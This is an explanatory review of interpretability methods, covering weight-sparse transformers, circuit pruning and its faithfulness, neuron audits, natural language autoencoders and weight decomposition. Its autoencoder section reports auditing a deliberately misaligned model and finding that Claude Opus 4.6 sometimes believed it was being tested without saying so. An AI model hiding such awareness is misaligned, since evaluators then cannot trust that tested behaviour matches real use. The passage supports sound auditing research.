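The next step calculates an adjustment for all five weights, including the zeros. A removed connection can therefore return if a single adjustment makes its weight larger than one of those kept. Every matrix keeps the same fraction of its weights, and the rule also applies to biases and token embeddings.

Training begins with all the weights in use. The number allowed to be nonzero then falls steadily over the first half of training, or the first 80 percent for the largest and sparsest models, until about 1 weight in 1,000 remains in the sparsest models. Each neuron keeps at least four nonzero weights where possible, since a neuron with fewer might never become active again.

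The researchers also limited activations, though less strictly than connections. Wherever a component reads from the residual stream, writes to it or computes something in between, the model keeps only the strongest quarter of the values. Some activation sparsity improved the trade-off between performance and interpretability, but too much made it worse.

One part of the model stays dense, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens in the 2,048-token vocabulary, or about 4 million numbers. It adjusts the score of each possible next token based only on the current token. The table is simple to interpret, and without it the model would have to use some of its few connections to memorise which tokens tend to follow which.

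### Finding a circuit by pruning

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python code. In one task, it has to close a string with either a single or a double quotation mark. In another, it has to choose between ".add" and "+=", depending on whether a variable holds a set or a string.

For each task they looked for the smallest circuit that could do it. A circuit consists of nodes, such as single neurons or single channels of an attention head, and edges, which are the nonzero weights between them. Each node gets an adjustable number τ that decides whether the circuit keeps it:

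- if τ is positive, the node keeps its value x
- if τ is negative, the node is stuck at x̄, its average value over the training text

Fixing a node at its average is called mean ablation. It removes whatever the node reveals about the current input, but the later layers still receive a typical value. The numbers τ are trained to minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets the price of a node. A switch between on and off has no slope for training to follow, so the procedure uses the slope of a smooth curve in its place. The target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the correct continuation a probability of about 86 percent. The same nodes stay in or out for every prompt and every token. An attribution graph, by contrast, describes one prompt at a time.

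The researchers compared a sparse and a dense model with the same loss on general Python code. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth the size of the dense model's at any given task loss. They also ran the test in reverse, removing the circuit and keeping the rest of the network, and performance on the tasks collapsed. By these two tests, the circuits are sufficient and necessary for the tasks.

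Making a model sparser at a fixed size made its circuits smaller and its predictions worse. Widening the model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improved both. The 16-fold figure, however, comes from comparing models of equal loss, and the sparse one needed far more compute to reach that loss.

### Closing a string

Small circuits aren't necessarily understandable, so the researchers spent about a day on each of three circuits, chosen because they looked simple. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges.

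An attention head computes a query for the current token, and a key and a value for every token so far. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score for each token, uses softmax to turn the scores into shares that add up to 1, and outputs the average of the values weighted by those shares.

The circuit works in two steps:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive at an opening quotation mark of either kind. A second neuron is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
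2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. The query at the last token is always the same positive number, so the head attends to the opening mark and copies its type.

Suppose the string's opening mark gets a score of 8 and the 19 other tokens get 0. The opening mark's share is then over 99 percent. If the mark's value is 1 when it is double and −1 when it is single, the output is about 0.99 or −0.99, and the sign determines which closing mark the model predicts.

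The researchers tested the claim that the query is constant by fixing it across all the training text. This raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, compared with 0.000147 when they zeroed the output. The simplification therefore captures most, but not all, of what this part of the model does.

The circuit uses 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues were optimistic that someone could find such a circuit by reading the weights alone, without the task in mind. Some, but not all, of the circuit's nodes kept a single meaning across the whole training distribution.

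### Counting brackets, and a failure the circuit predicted

Another task is to close a list with "]" if it is flat and "]]" if it is nested. The model tracks nesting depth in three steps. First, the representation of an opening bracket activates a few channels that serve as bracket detectors. Next, an attention head with almost no query weights every token equally, so it outputs the average of the detector over all the text so far. Finally, a second head turns this average into a yes-or-no signal. Its softmax includes a learned constant alongside the real tokens, so the head outputs almost nothing until the depth signal is strong enough to outweigh the constant.

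An average is a poor way to count brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, the model predicts "]]" whenever the average exceeds 0.15.

| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | ] (correct) |
| Nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | ]] (correct) |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray bracket | 2 | 12 | 0.17 | ]] (wrong) |
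| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | ] (wrong) |

Both errors occurred in practice. An unmatched bracket in a comment made the model close a flat list twice. On long nested lists, the unpruned model failed to predict "]]", and its errors varied with the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists.

This is better evidence than the pruning score, because the circuit predicted mistakes on inputs that nobody had used to find it. The dense models also failed on these inputs, which suggests that they too measure depth by some kind of average. But different mechanisms can fail on the same inputs, and nobody traced the mechanism in the dense models.

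The bracket circuit was also much harder to isolate. Its channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out other components with another 1,217 connections. They removed some parts that seemed redundant and rescaled others to compensate. They warn that this can hide superposition. They doubted that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task. For more complex tasks, they found that concepts were still spread across several nodes that also had other functions.

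### Whether pruning can invent a circuit

Pruning can find a set of nodes that does the task but may not be the set the model uses. Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the work with two-layer models trained on simple English stories. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and the advantage was weaker on the third.

Drori then tested the pruning procedure on a nonsensical task. After an opening such as "when leo went to the woods", the right answer was "is" for a male name and "when" for a female one. No model would have learned this from stories, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 percent of the time. The real task that the nonsensical one was based on, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

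In a further test, the model read prompts like "when rita was at the house, alex hugged" and had to choose "her" or "him" to match the first name. The prompts used for pruning always had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. The full model wasn't using this shortcut, because it was right 81 percent of the time when both names had the same gender. Drori ran the pruning 100 times, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of these produced circuits that used the shortcut, and those circuits almost always failed when the genders matched. Some nodes also changed meaning. For example, one neuron responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the pruned one.

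Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages (mean ablation) because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought averages might have been more faithful. He blames the pruning method, not weight-sparse training. Gao and colleagues had called mean ablation an imperfect test and reported that their circuits fail a stricter one, which requires any two values an explanation treats as equivalent to be interchangeable.

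These results weaken the 16-fold figure more than they weaken the worked examples, because the figure depends entirely on what pruning finds. The test of necessity helps only a little, since it shows that the nodes matter to the model but not that they do what the circuit suggests. For the worked examples, the researchers checked their descriptions of the string and bracket circuits by changing individual activations, and the bracket circuit also predicted errors in the unpruned model. Drori's shortcut circuits would have failed that kind of test.

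### Reading one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked, without using pruning or tasks, whether they could briefly describe when a single weight matters across all the text a model might see.

They set one weight to zero and recorded how much the model's predictions changed at each token. A language model read the passages where the change was greatest and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, each in the form of a small Python function that answers yes or no for every token. To test a description, they restored the weight only at the tokens where the answer was yes:

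recovery = 1 − (L_yes − L₀) / (L_removed − L₀)

Here L₀ is the loss of the intact model, L_removed is the loss with the weight removed, and L_yes is the loss with the weight restored at the "yes" tokens. If removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 and restoring it at those tokens leaves an increase of 0.0001, the recovery is 0.75. They also restored the weight only at the "no" tokens, which should recover almost nothing. A description passed if recovery was at least 0.75 for the "yes" tokens and at most 0.25 for the "no" tokens, and if the answer was yes for no more than half of all tokens. One weight in OpenAI's model passed easily with the description "the token is import or from".

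The language model might have described quirks of the passages it read, so the researchers retested each description on ten fresh samples of text.

| Model | Weights that pass on the original text (percent) | Weights that pass reliably on fresh text (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

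The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The difference between sparse and dense models is large, and its direction was the same whichever of four language models wrote the descriptions, although the rates varied by up to about 30 percentage points. The difference is partly expected, because a dense model spreads each job over many weights, so a single weight tends to have a small effect that is hard to distinguish from noise. Roughly a quarter of the sparse models' most influential weights passed.

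The study concludes that most parameters of a sparse model can be explained, but this includes the zeros, which need no explanation. In the best model, about 85 percent of the weights that do something failed the test. Some of these may have a clear role that a Python function can't express, such as responding to mentions of people. Even a description that passes is incomplete, because it covers when a weight matters but not what it contributes.

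The method did show detail that a neuron's label would leave out. One neuron in OpenAI's model seemed simply to detect numbers, but its nine incoming weights had separate conditions, including one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers.

### Why sparse models cost so much

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as dense models of comparable ability, even though a model with only 1 in 1,000 of its weights nonzero should in principle need very little arithmetic.

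Part of the reason is that the fastest circuits on a modern graphics chip multiply whole blocks of neighbouring numbers, and nonzero weights scattered at random don't fill such blocks. The chip therefore either multiplies mostly zeros or uses its general-purpose circuits. On Nvidia's H100, the general-purpose circuits perform about 60 trillion operations per second, compared with 989 trillion for the block circuits. The general-purpose circuits were still faster when fewer than 1 percent of the weights were nonzero, but the team's training setup couldn't take advantage of this.

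Training also takes extra compute and memory. It starts from a dense model, and every step computes an update for each weight, including those set to zero, to decide which connections to keep. The optimiser also stores running averages for all the weights. Many neurons stop activating during training, which wastes the compute used on them.

The researchers list several ways better software could reduce the penalty, but they don't think it can disappear entirely. Even a chip designed for sparse models would need a separate route from memory for each weight, which takes up space that a chip for dense models can use for arithmetic.

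The researchers also had difficulty scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits interpretable. Training on more text lowered the loss but generally made the pruned circuits larger. They concluded that sparse models are unlikely ever to be as capable as the best dense ones, and proposed building a series of interpretable models up to about the level of GPT-3, a model OpenAI released in 2020. If sparse and dense models share the same kinds of circuit, researchers could use this series to learn what to look for in larger systems.

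### Bridges to an existing model

Readable models only indirectly help someone who wants to understand the model people use. In the post on kinds of sparsity, the OpenAI author calls training an interpretable model from scratch a downside of the method, but accepts it because it makes the circuits so clean. The team therefore tried to connect a sparse model to an existing dense one.

They trained the two models side by side, with a bridge before every attention block and every MLP. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. A bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the channels of another working model. One term in the loss penalises translation errors. Another penalises differences between the dense model's predictions and those of hybrids, which take their early layers from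 one model and their later layers from the other. Even a four-layer model allows many other mixtures, so training covers only hybrids that switch models once.

A researcher can then find a channel in the sparse model, change it and use the bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, the prompt contained a string opened with a double quotation mark, and the researchers set the sparse model's quote-type channel to the value it would have for a single quotation mark. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. In the other test, they changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon. The dense model became more likely to add a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

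Both results come from small four-layer models, and the team calls them preliminary. They show that a readable channel can correspond to a direction that the dense model uses, but not that the dense model reaches its answer by the same steps. Training with bridges still takes extra compute, because the sparse model has to match the dense one's performance. The researchers suggest saving compute by training a bridged model on a narrow range of text, such as cases of deception or refusal.

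### Making an existing model sparser

A cheaper option is to start from a finished model and make only its attention sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, added a gate to each possible connection between two tokens in an attention head. The gate is open with a probability that depends on the query q and key k:

P(open) = 1 / (1 + e^(−q·k))

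A closed gate blocks the connection completely, whereas softmax alone would still give it a small weight. Further training then minimises the expected number of open gates while keeping the loss below a limit. The procedure automatically closes more gates while the loss is under the limit and gives more weight to prediction when the loss rises above it.

The final models kept 0.22 percent of attention connections in GPT-2 and 0.44 percent in OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In GPT-2 that is far less than one connection per token in each head, so most heads do nothing at most tokens. The paper describes performance as unchanged, though the loss rose slightly. Training set a loss limit of 3.50 for GPT-2, up from 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, up from 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their limits.

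Depending on the task, the sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer attention heads and 5 to 97 times fewer connections to account for 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. When GPT-2 had to copy a sequence of letters, for example, the number of heads fell from 61 to 9.

Sparse attention also helps with a weakness of attribution graphs, which take the attention pattern as given. Draye and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and studied the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is". In the sparse version, five heads carried most of the influence from the latents for "large" to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original. With so few heads, the researchers could trace why those heads attended to "large", and found that latents for both "opposite" and "large" had shaped its keys.

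They still needed a dictionary, because the method leaves the MLPs as polysemantic as before. The method also retrains the model, so the circuits it finds are those of the retrained version. A limit on the loss keeps the average performance of the original and retrained versions close, but it doesn't guarantee that they compute answers in the same way.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to make connections sparse without retraining the original model. The method approximates a weight matrix W by the product of two mostly zero matrices, A and B. Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The researchers choose A and B so that AB gives nearly the same results as W on a sample of real activations. For a single matrix, this matched a transcoder's accuracy using less than 1 percent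 of the data, and the resulting circuits needed fewer connections. It worked on one matrix at a time in models of up to 27 billion parameters. When the researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 at once, errors built up and they had to fine-tune the remaining nonzero values. They mainly measured how small the circuits were, not whether a person could understand them.

### Two prices for two kinds of readability

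Guide Labs found that its concept layer shifts the loss by a small amount that stays fixed as models grow, and it expects the layer to make up less than 1 percent of the parameters in the largest models. The penalty for built-in interpretability seems to depend heavily on the method, since models trained with few connections can need 100 to 1,000 times the compute.

| Design | What it constrains | What it leaves alone | Reported cost |
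|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | The representation just before the output | Neurons and connections in earlier layers | A small, fixed shift in loss |
| Sparse post-training | Attention between tokens | MLPs and the residual stream | A rise in loss of about 0.02 to 0.04, plus further training |
| Weight-sparse transformers | Nearly every connection in the model | What the units mean | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |

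The figures aren't on a common scale, because one is a difference in loss at equal compute and another is a difference in compute at equal ability. OpenAI's models are also far smaller than Steerling and were trained only on Python code.

More importantly, the designs make different things readable. Steerling names the variables that feed its output. In a weight-sparse model, a reader can follow the connections but has to work out what each unit means, and training doesn't ensure that it means only one thing. A fully readable model would need understandable variables and traceable computation throughout. We can't infer much about the overhead of such a model from Steerling's small offset, because most of Steerling's network is unconstrained. The OpenAI figure could be too high, since some of it comes from hardware and training methods that might improve. It could also be too low, because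 the circuits for harder tasks were only partly readable even in the weight-sparse models.

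## Explaining a trained network without a dictionary

Researchers can explain a trained network without fitting a dictionary to it. In 2026 they published work on three alternatives: interpreting the network's own neurons, translating its activations into sentences, and splitting its weights into simpler pieces. The researchers who study neurons challenge dictionary learning most directly, because they dispute the idea that neurons respond to too many unrelated things to be interpreted.

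### A second look at the cat and car neuron

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published an essay called "Neural Networks are Already Clean". In it he argues against a view he helped establish in 2020, when he co-wrote the work that presented one InceptionV1 neuron, which responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars, as a mixture of unrelated things.

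Cammarata now thinks the neuron detects V shapes, which a cat's pointed face and a car seen at an angle have in common. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that the neuron also responds to the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. These extra cases support the V-shape description better than the cats and cars do, because a description made up to cover two categories would probably not fit a third. On 30 October Cammarata clarified that the neuron still detects cats and cars, so a later layer needs information from other neurons to tell them apart.

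The essay gives five possible reasons why a neuron seems to have several meanings. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes them in his newsletter, thezvi:

- The researcher's tools are too crude.
- The tools are adequate, but the explanation someone made with them is poor.
- The network learned badly because of its design or training data.
- The neuron branched out in a few related directions as it learned, which Cammarata calls recursive generalization.
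- The network packed unrelated things into one neuron because they rarely occur together, which is superposition.

Cammarata argues that the first four explain nearly all the early evidence. His example of recursive generalization is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step groups inputs that are useful for the network to treat alike, but someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" would call the neuron polysemantic.

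In another case, a neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to web addresses written in base64. Cammarata decoded the addresses and found words containing "pr", and translating the Bengali suggested the same connection. The neuron with four meanings that Bricken and colleagues found in their one-layer transformer might have a similar explanation, or it might really mix unrelated meanings because the model is too small to separate them.

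With enough ingenuity, people can find something in common among almost any set of examples. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, an enthusiastic account of the essay, describes a hypothetical neuron that responds to sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit and ceramic tiles, all of which Italy produces. The explanation that the neuron detects Italian products would be convincing if it correctly predicted a response to Italian insulin and none to insulin from elsewhere. Without such a test, the explanation might reflect only the interpreter's knowledge of what Italy produces.

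Recursive generalization and superposition also make different predictions about how neurons develop. If Cammarata is right, copies of the model saved during training should show a neuron's meanings appearing one after another, each related to an earlier one. Superposition instead depends on the meanings rarely occurring together.

Some evidence suggests that the groupings are not arbitrary. *Signal in the Noise* examined apparently unrelated features that interfere with each other inside two small models. Interventions based on the interference patterns those models shared also changed the predictions of larger Llama and Gemma models. If each network had packed its features at random, the patterns should not have carried over. But superposition doesn't require random packing, since networks trained on similar text could pack their features in similar ways.

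### What a neuron pole is

In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, Cammarata estimated that about 90 percent of the model's neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 percent or so have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. Goodfire reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

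The poles are the positive and negative ends of a neuron's activity. A ReLU neuron has only a positive end, but each neuron in Qwen3 multiplies two readings of its input x:

a = s(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are lists of weights, and s is a smooth function similar to ReLU. When g · x is large, the neuron's value can be strongly positive or strongly negative, depending on the sign of u · x. Strongly positive and strongly negative values can push the output in opposite directions, so it makes sense to describe them separately.

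Counting poles can also make a network look cleaner than counting neurons would. If each of 100 neurons responds to French text at its positive end and to tax law at its negative end, every neuron has two meanings even though each of the 200 poles has only one. The estimate of 90 percent therefore doesn't mean that 90 percent of neurons have a single meaning.

The figures also depend on the thresholds that Cammarata chose, including how large an offshoot can be before it counts as a second function. Mowshowitz's summary of the claim allows that a neuron's weak activations may serve other functions. Bricken and colleagues sampled every level of activity when they rated their latents, because labels based on strong responses had misled researchers before. Until Goodfire publishes the technical companion paper it has promised, outsiders can't easily judge how much a stricter definition would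 change the estimates.

### Why the old and new percentages aren't comparable

Many readers compared the 90 percent with a much lower figure from a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, in which GPT-4 wrote short explanations of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that the explanations captured more than half the variance in activity for only 5,203 of about 307,000 neurons, or 1.7 percent. Cammarata has since re-examined 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and thinks about 70 percent have one main meaning, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*.

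| Model and date | What was counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons | A short explanation captures over half the variance | 1.7 percent |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | A sample of 500 neurons | One main meaning | About 70 percent |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90 percent |

A neuron can meet the newer standard but fail the older one. Suppose a neuron's main job occurs on 1 token in 100. On those tokens its value is 2 half the time and 6 the other half, and on all other tokens it is either −0.5 or 0.5. All of its strong responses belong to one job. But even a description that identifies those tokens perfectly captures only about 36 percent of the variance, because it doesn't distinguish values of 2 from values of 6 or predict the small variation on other tokens.

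Mowshowitz objected that there had been no "apples-to-apples jump from 1.7% to 90%". The re-examination of GPT-2 XL removes one difference, since the model is the same. Sampling error can't explain the gap either, because a random sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of about 4 percentage points. But better tools, better explanations and a looser standard could all have contributed, and the published percentages don't separate their effects. Scoring the new explanations by the 2023 method would show how much the explanations had improved.

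### How other researchers responded

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, he thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. He also worries about completeness, since a neuron with a harmless label could contribute to something dangerous when it is active with others.

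Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, according to a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage in *Media Monitor* (2026). Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of what happens inside the best models. His figure and Cammarata's can both be right, because researchers can give most neurons a plausible label in an audit and still explain almost nothing about how the neurons produce an answer together.

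Cammarata compares interpretability to a crossword, in which each solved entry constrains the others, so understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts connected with deception. He also now sees neurons less as detectors and more as gates that control what passes through the network. If so, a label for the inputs that activate a neuron describes only part of what the neuron does. He calls the idea that this approach might be most of what researchers need "highly speculative".

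The essay goes against the usual view in the field. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consensus that researchers need a unit of explanation other than the neuron. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) treat polysemanticity as widespread in language models.

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) reports that in small trained MLPs, a substantial fraction of neurons each respond predominantly to one cluster of inputs. So ordinary training can produce specialised neurons, at least when the inputs fall into clusters.

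*Sparse Transformer* (2026) shows that the compression assumed by the superposition hypothesis is possible with features learned from real text. The researchers trained an ordinary dense layer with 1,024 neurons to imitate a language model layer with 8,192 neurons, only a few of which can be active at once. The smaller layer's squared error was about 8 percent of what it would have been with no useful prediction, so a dense layer can reproduce most of the output of a sparse layer eight times as wide. But this dense layer learned by copying a wider one, which a language model trained on text doesn't have.

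### What the neuron claim means for dictionaries

If Cammarata is right, researchers could label the neurons directly and read the connections between them from the weights. They wouldn't need to train a second network and work out how its latents relate to the parts of the original. The argument that dictionaries are needed because neurons are unreadable would no longer apply to the MLPs of large models.

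Dictionaries could still find things that neuron labels miss. Neurons for V shapes, fur and whiskers might together indicate a cat, and a dictionary could have a latent for that combination even if no neuron is labelled "cat". The residual stream has no neurons to label, and Anthropic trained its Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries there. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, doesn't expect neurons to be enough. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*, he considers MLPs fairly sparse and tractable already, but expects researchers to need parameter decomposition for attention and, for the residual stream, a method that finds multi-dimensional subspaces.

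If Cammarata is wrong, a label for a neuron's main function will hide its other functions. That may be acceptable in a rough map of the network, but it is a serious problem in a search for a rare and dangerous behaviour, which could depend on weak activations or on the small offshoots that pass the audit.

Even then, it wouldn't follow that dictionaries work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, and that dictionary learning can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition. Finding such features therefore doesn't prove that the neurons were unreadable, and even if they were, the dictionary may not have found the right features.

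### Putting an activation into words

Even with a correct label for every neuron, a researcher would have to make sense of thousands of active neurons at each token. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead describes an activation in a few paragraphs of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and tested it on three Claude models (*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, 2026).

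An NLA has two parts, both of which start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one of the tokens in its prompt and writes a description of it.
2. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation from it.

The reconstructor never sees the original activation or the text the model was reading, so everything it knows has to come through the words. If h is the activation, z the verbalizer's description and R(z) the reconstruction, training minimises the average of

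‖h − R(z)‖²

A sparse autoencoder has a similar goal, but it expresses each activation as a weighted sum of directions from a fixed list. An NLA can use any sentence, so it can describe a relationship or a guess that no direction in the list represents.

An untrained copy used as the verbalizer writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation as input. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore began by having Claude Opus 4.5 summarise passages of text. They trained the verbalizer to produce each summary from the activation at the passage's last token, and the reconstructor to produce that activation from the summary.

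They then trained both parts on the reconstruction error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer needs reinforcement learning because gradients of the error can't pass back through its randomly sampled words. In the version for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones that lead to better reconstructions more likely.

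The researchers measured success by the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

This measure is 0 for a reconstructor that always guesses the mean activation and 1 for a perfect one. It was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 in the finished NLAs. As with a sparse autoencoder, the part of the activation they failed to reconstruct might still affect the model's output.

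### Why good reconstruction doesn't make the words true

The verbalizer could write "cats" whenever an activation represents tax law, and "tax law" whenever it represents cats. If the reconstructor learns the same code, it can rebuild these activations perfectly from false descriptions. The loss rewards descriptions that the reconstructor can use, whether or not a person would understand them correctly.

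Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the objective requires the text to be readable or related to the activation. Training on summaries gives the words their ordinary meanings at the start, and a KL divergence penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting too far during reinforcement learning. These measures make a private code less likely but don't rule it out.

The finished NLAs sometimes make false claims. When a passage mentioned a historical dynasty, for example, the description might name a king who wasn't in the passage. The training objective may encourage such errors, because the king's name could help the reconstructor find the right region of activation space. The researchers found that false details usually fitted the theme of the passage, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it appeared in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. They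 therefore read the descriptions for recurring themes and check important claims by other methods.

One such check used a rhyme. Claude Opus 4.6 received the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and completed the couplet with "rabbit". At the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers edited the description to be about a mouse, with cheese in place of carrots, and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference to the model's activation:

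h′ = h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here Δ is the reconstruction from the edited text minus the reconstruction from the original text, and α sets the strength of the change. Using the difference removes errors that the two reconstructions share. When α was large enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended with "mouse" or "house". The intervention worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, but it shows that the description contained information about something that affected the model's choice of rhyme.

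NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model was fixated on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. The descriptions didn't have to be correct in every detail, because the researchers could confirm the cause in the data.

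### The auditing test

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also gave NLAs to AI agents to help them find out what was wrong with another model. Researchers had deliberately trained that model to be misaligned, so they knew the right answer. Agents with an NLA found the root cause more often than the comparison agents, and could do so without access to the training data that had caused the problem.

For real models, there is no known answer to check the descriptions against. During the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, NLA descriptions indicated that the model sometimes believed it was being tested but didn't say so. These indications were more common in tests than in real conversations, and less common when researchers rewrote the tests to be more realistic, as one would expect if the descriptions were right. This pattern is weaker evidence about any single conversation, because the verbalizer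 could be responding to signs that a prompt is artificial, even if the model hadn't interpreted the prompt as a test.

The method assumes that language can express the important information in an activation and that a copy of the model can learn to put it into words. It doesn't show how the model computed that information or which parts of the network use it. The explanation also comes from two large neural networks that are unexplained.

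### Splitting the weights

A network's activations show what is happening in it on a given input, but its weights determine what it does with those activations. Parameter decomposition therefore tries to split the weights into simple components, each responsible for one operation.

*Untangling Neural Network Mechanisms*, The Cognitive Revolution's introduction to the work of Goodfire's Lee Sharkey, illustrates why decomposing a network's weights might reveal something that a dictionary misses. Some networks represent the days of the week as seven points around a circle, so moving to the next day is a single rotation, of about 51 degrees if the points are evenly spaced. A dictionary might list a separate latent for each day and leave out the arrangement that makes the rotation possible. A decomposition of the weights could in principle find the rotation itself.

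The method writes a weight matrix W as a sum of components, each of which reads one direction v from the input and writes one direction u to the output:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

A sum alone isn't informative, because every matrix can be split in many ways. Take a matrix that doubles both of its inputs. These two splits give exactly the same matrix:

| Split | Component 1, given (1, 0) | Component 2, given (1, 0) | Total |
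|---|---|---|---|
| One component per input | (2, 0) | (0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| One for the sum of the inputs, one for their difference | (1, 1) | (1, −1) | (2, 0) |

The best decomposition depends on the data as well as the weights. If only one input is usually present at a time, the split with one component per input is simpler, because the absent input's component can be removed without changing the result. If the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1), the other split is simpler.

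In a version that Bushnaq and colleagues published in 2026, a learned selector decides which components matter for each input. As Yan and colleagues describe it, training balances three goals:

- The components should add up to the original weights.
- The model should make nearly the same predictions when it uses only the selected components, as measured by the KL divergence.
- The selector should choose as few components as possible.

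This approach assumes that a network's computation consists of many operations and that any one input needs only a few of them. Dictionary learning makes the same sparsity assumption about features. A successful decomposition would show which operations the network used to produce an answer. Researchers would still have to work out what each operation means and why the selector chose it.

Yan and colleagues tested this version by using it to replace one matrix at a time in several language models. With its original objective, it didn't preserve the models' predictions well enough for them to include it in their comparison of circuits. They got it to work by changing the objective so that the components had to reproduce the matrix's output instead of the whole model's predictions. Their result shows a practical difficulty with the method, but they were proposing a competing method and chose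 the setting for the test.

### Fixed sparse paths through a matrix

The competitor is sparse weight decomposition, which replaces W with two mostly zero matrices, A and B. It has no selector. The same connections exist for every input, and the method limits how many there are:

minimise the average of ‖hW − hAB‖², with at most K nonzero weights in A and B together

Here h is an activation that enters the matrix, written as a row. Using real activations lets the method weigh errors by how much they change the output. Suppose one number in h is usually about 10 and another about 0.1. An error of 0.1 in a weight attached to the larger number changes the output by 1, while the same error on the smaller number changes it by 0.01. The method therefore uses its limited connections where they affect the output most. Yan and colleagues also tested a version that needs no data and treats every direction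 of the input as equally important.

The researchers compared circuits only when the replacements' effects on the model's loss were within 0.001 of each other. Sparse weight decomposition typically needed fewer connections than transcoders or the modified parameter decomposition to reproduce a behaviour, and removing fewer connections was enough to disrupt it. To check that the sparse connections were responsible for this advantage, the researchers also split matrices into dense factors, which reproduced the original matrices exactly but didn't give the same advantage.

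However, counting connections favours this method. A component from parameter decomposition can do something simple, like rotating the days of the week, and still connect to nearly every number in the activation, so it would look complicated by this count.

Sparse weight decomposition also assumes that the individual numbers in an activation are a good starting point. That is plausible where the numbers are neurons, especially if Cammarata is right about neurons. It is less obvious for the residual stream, where a rotation could turn a path with few connections into one with thousands without changing the model's predictions.

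## Does the dictionary describe what the network computes?

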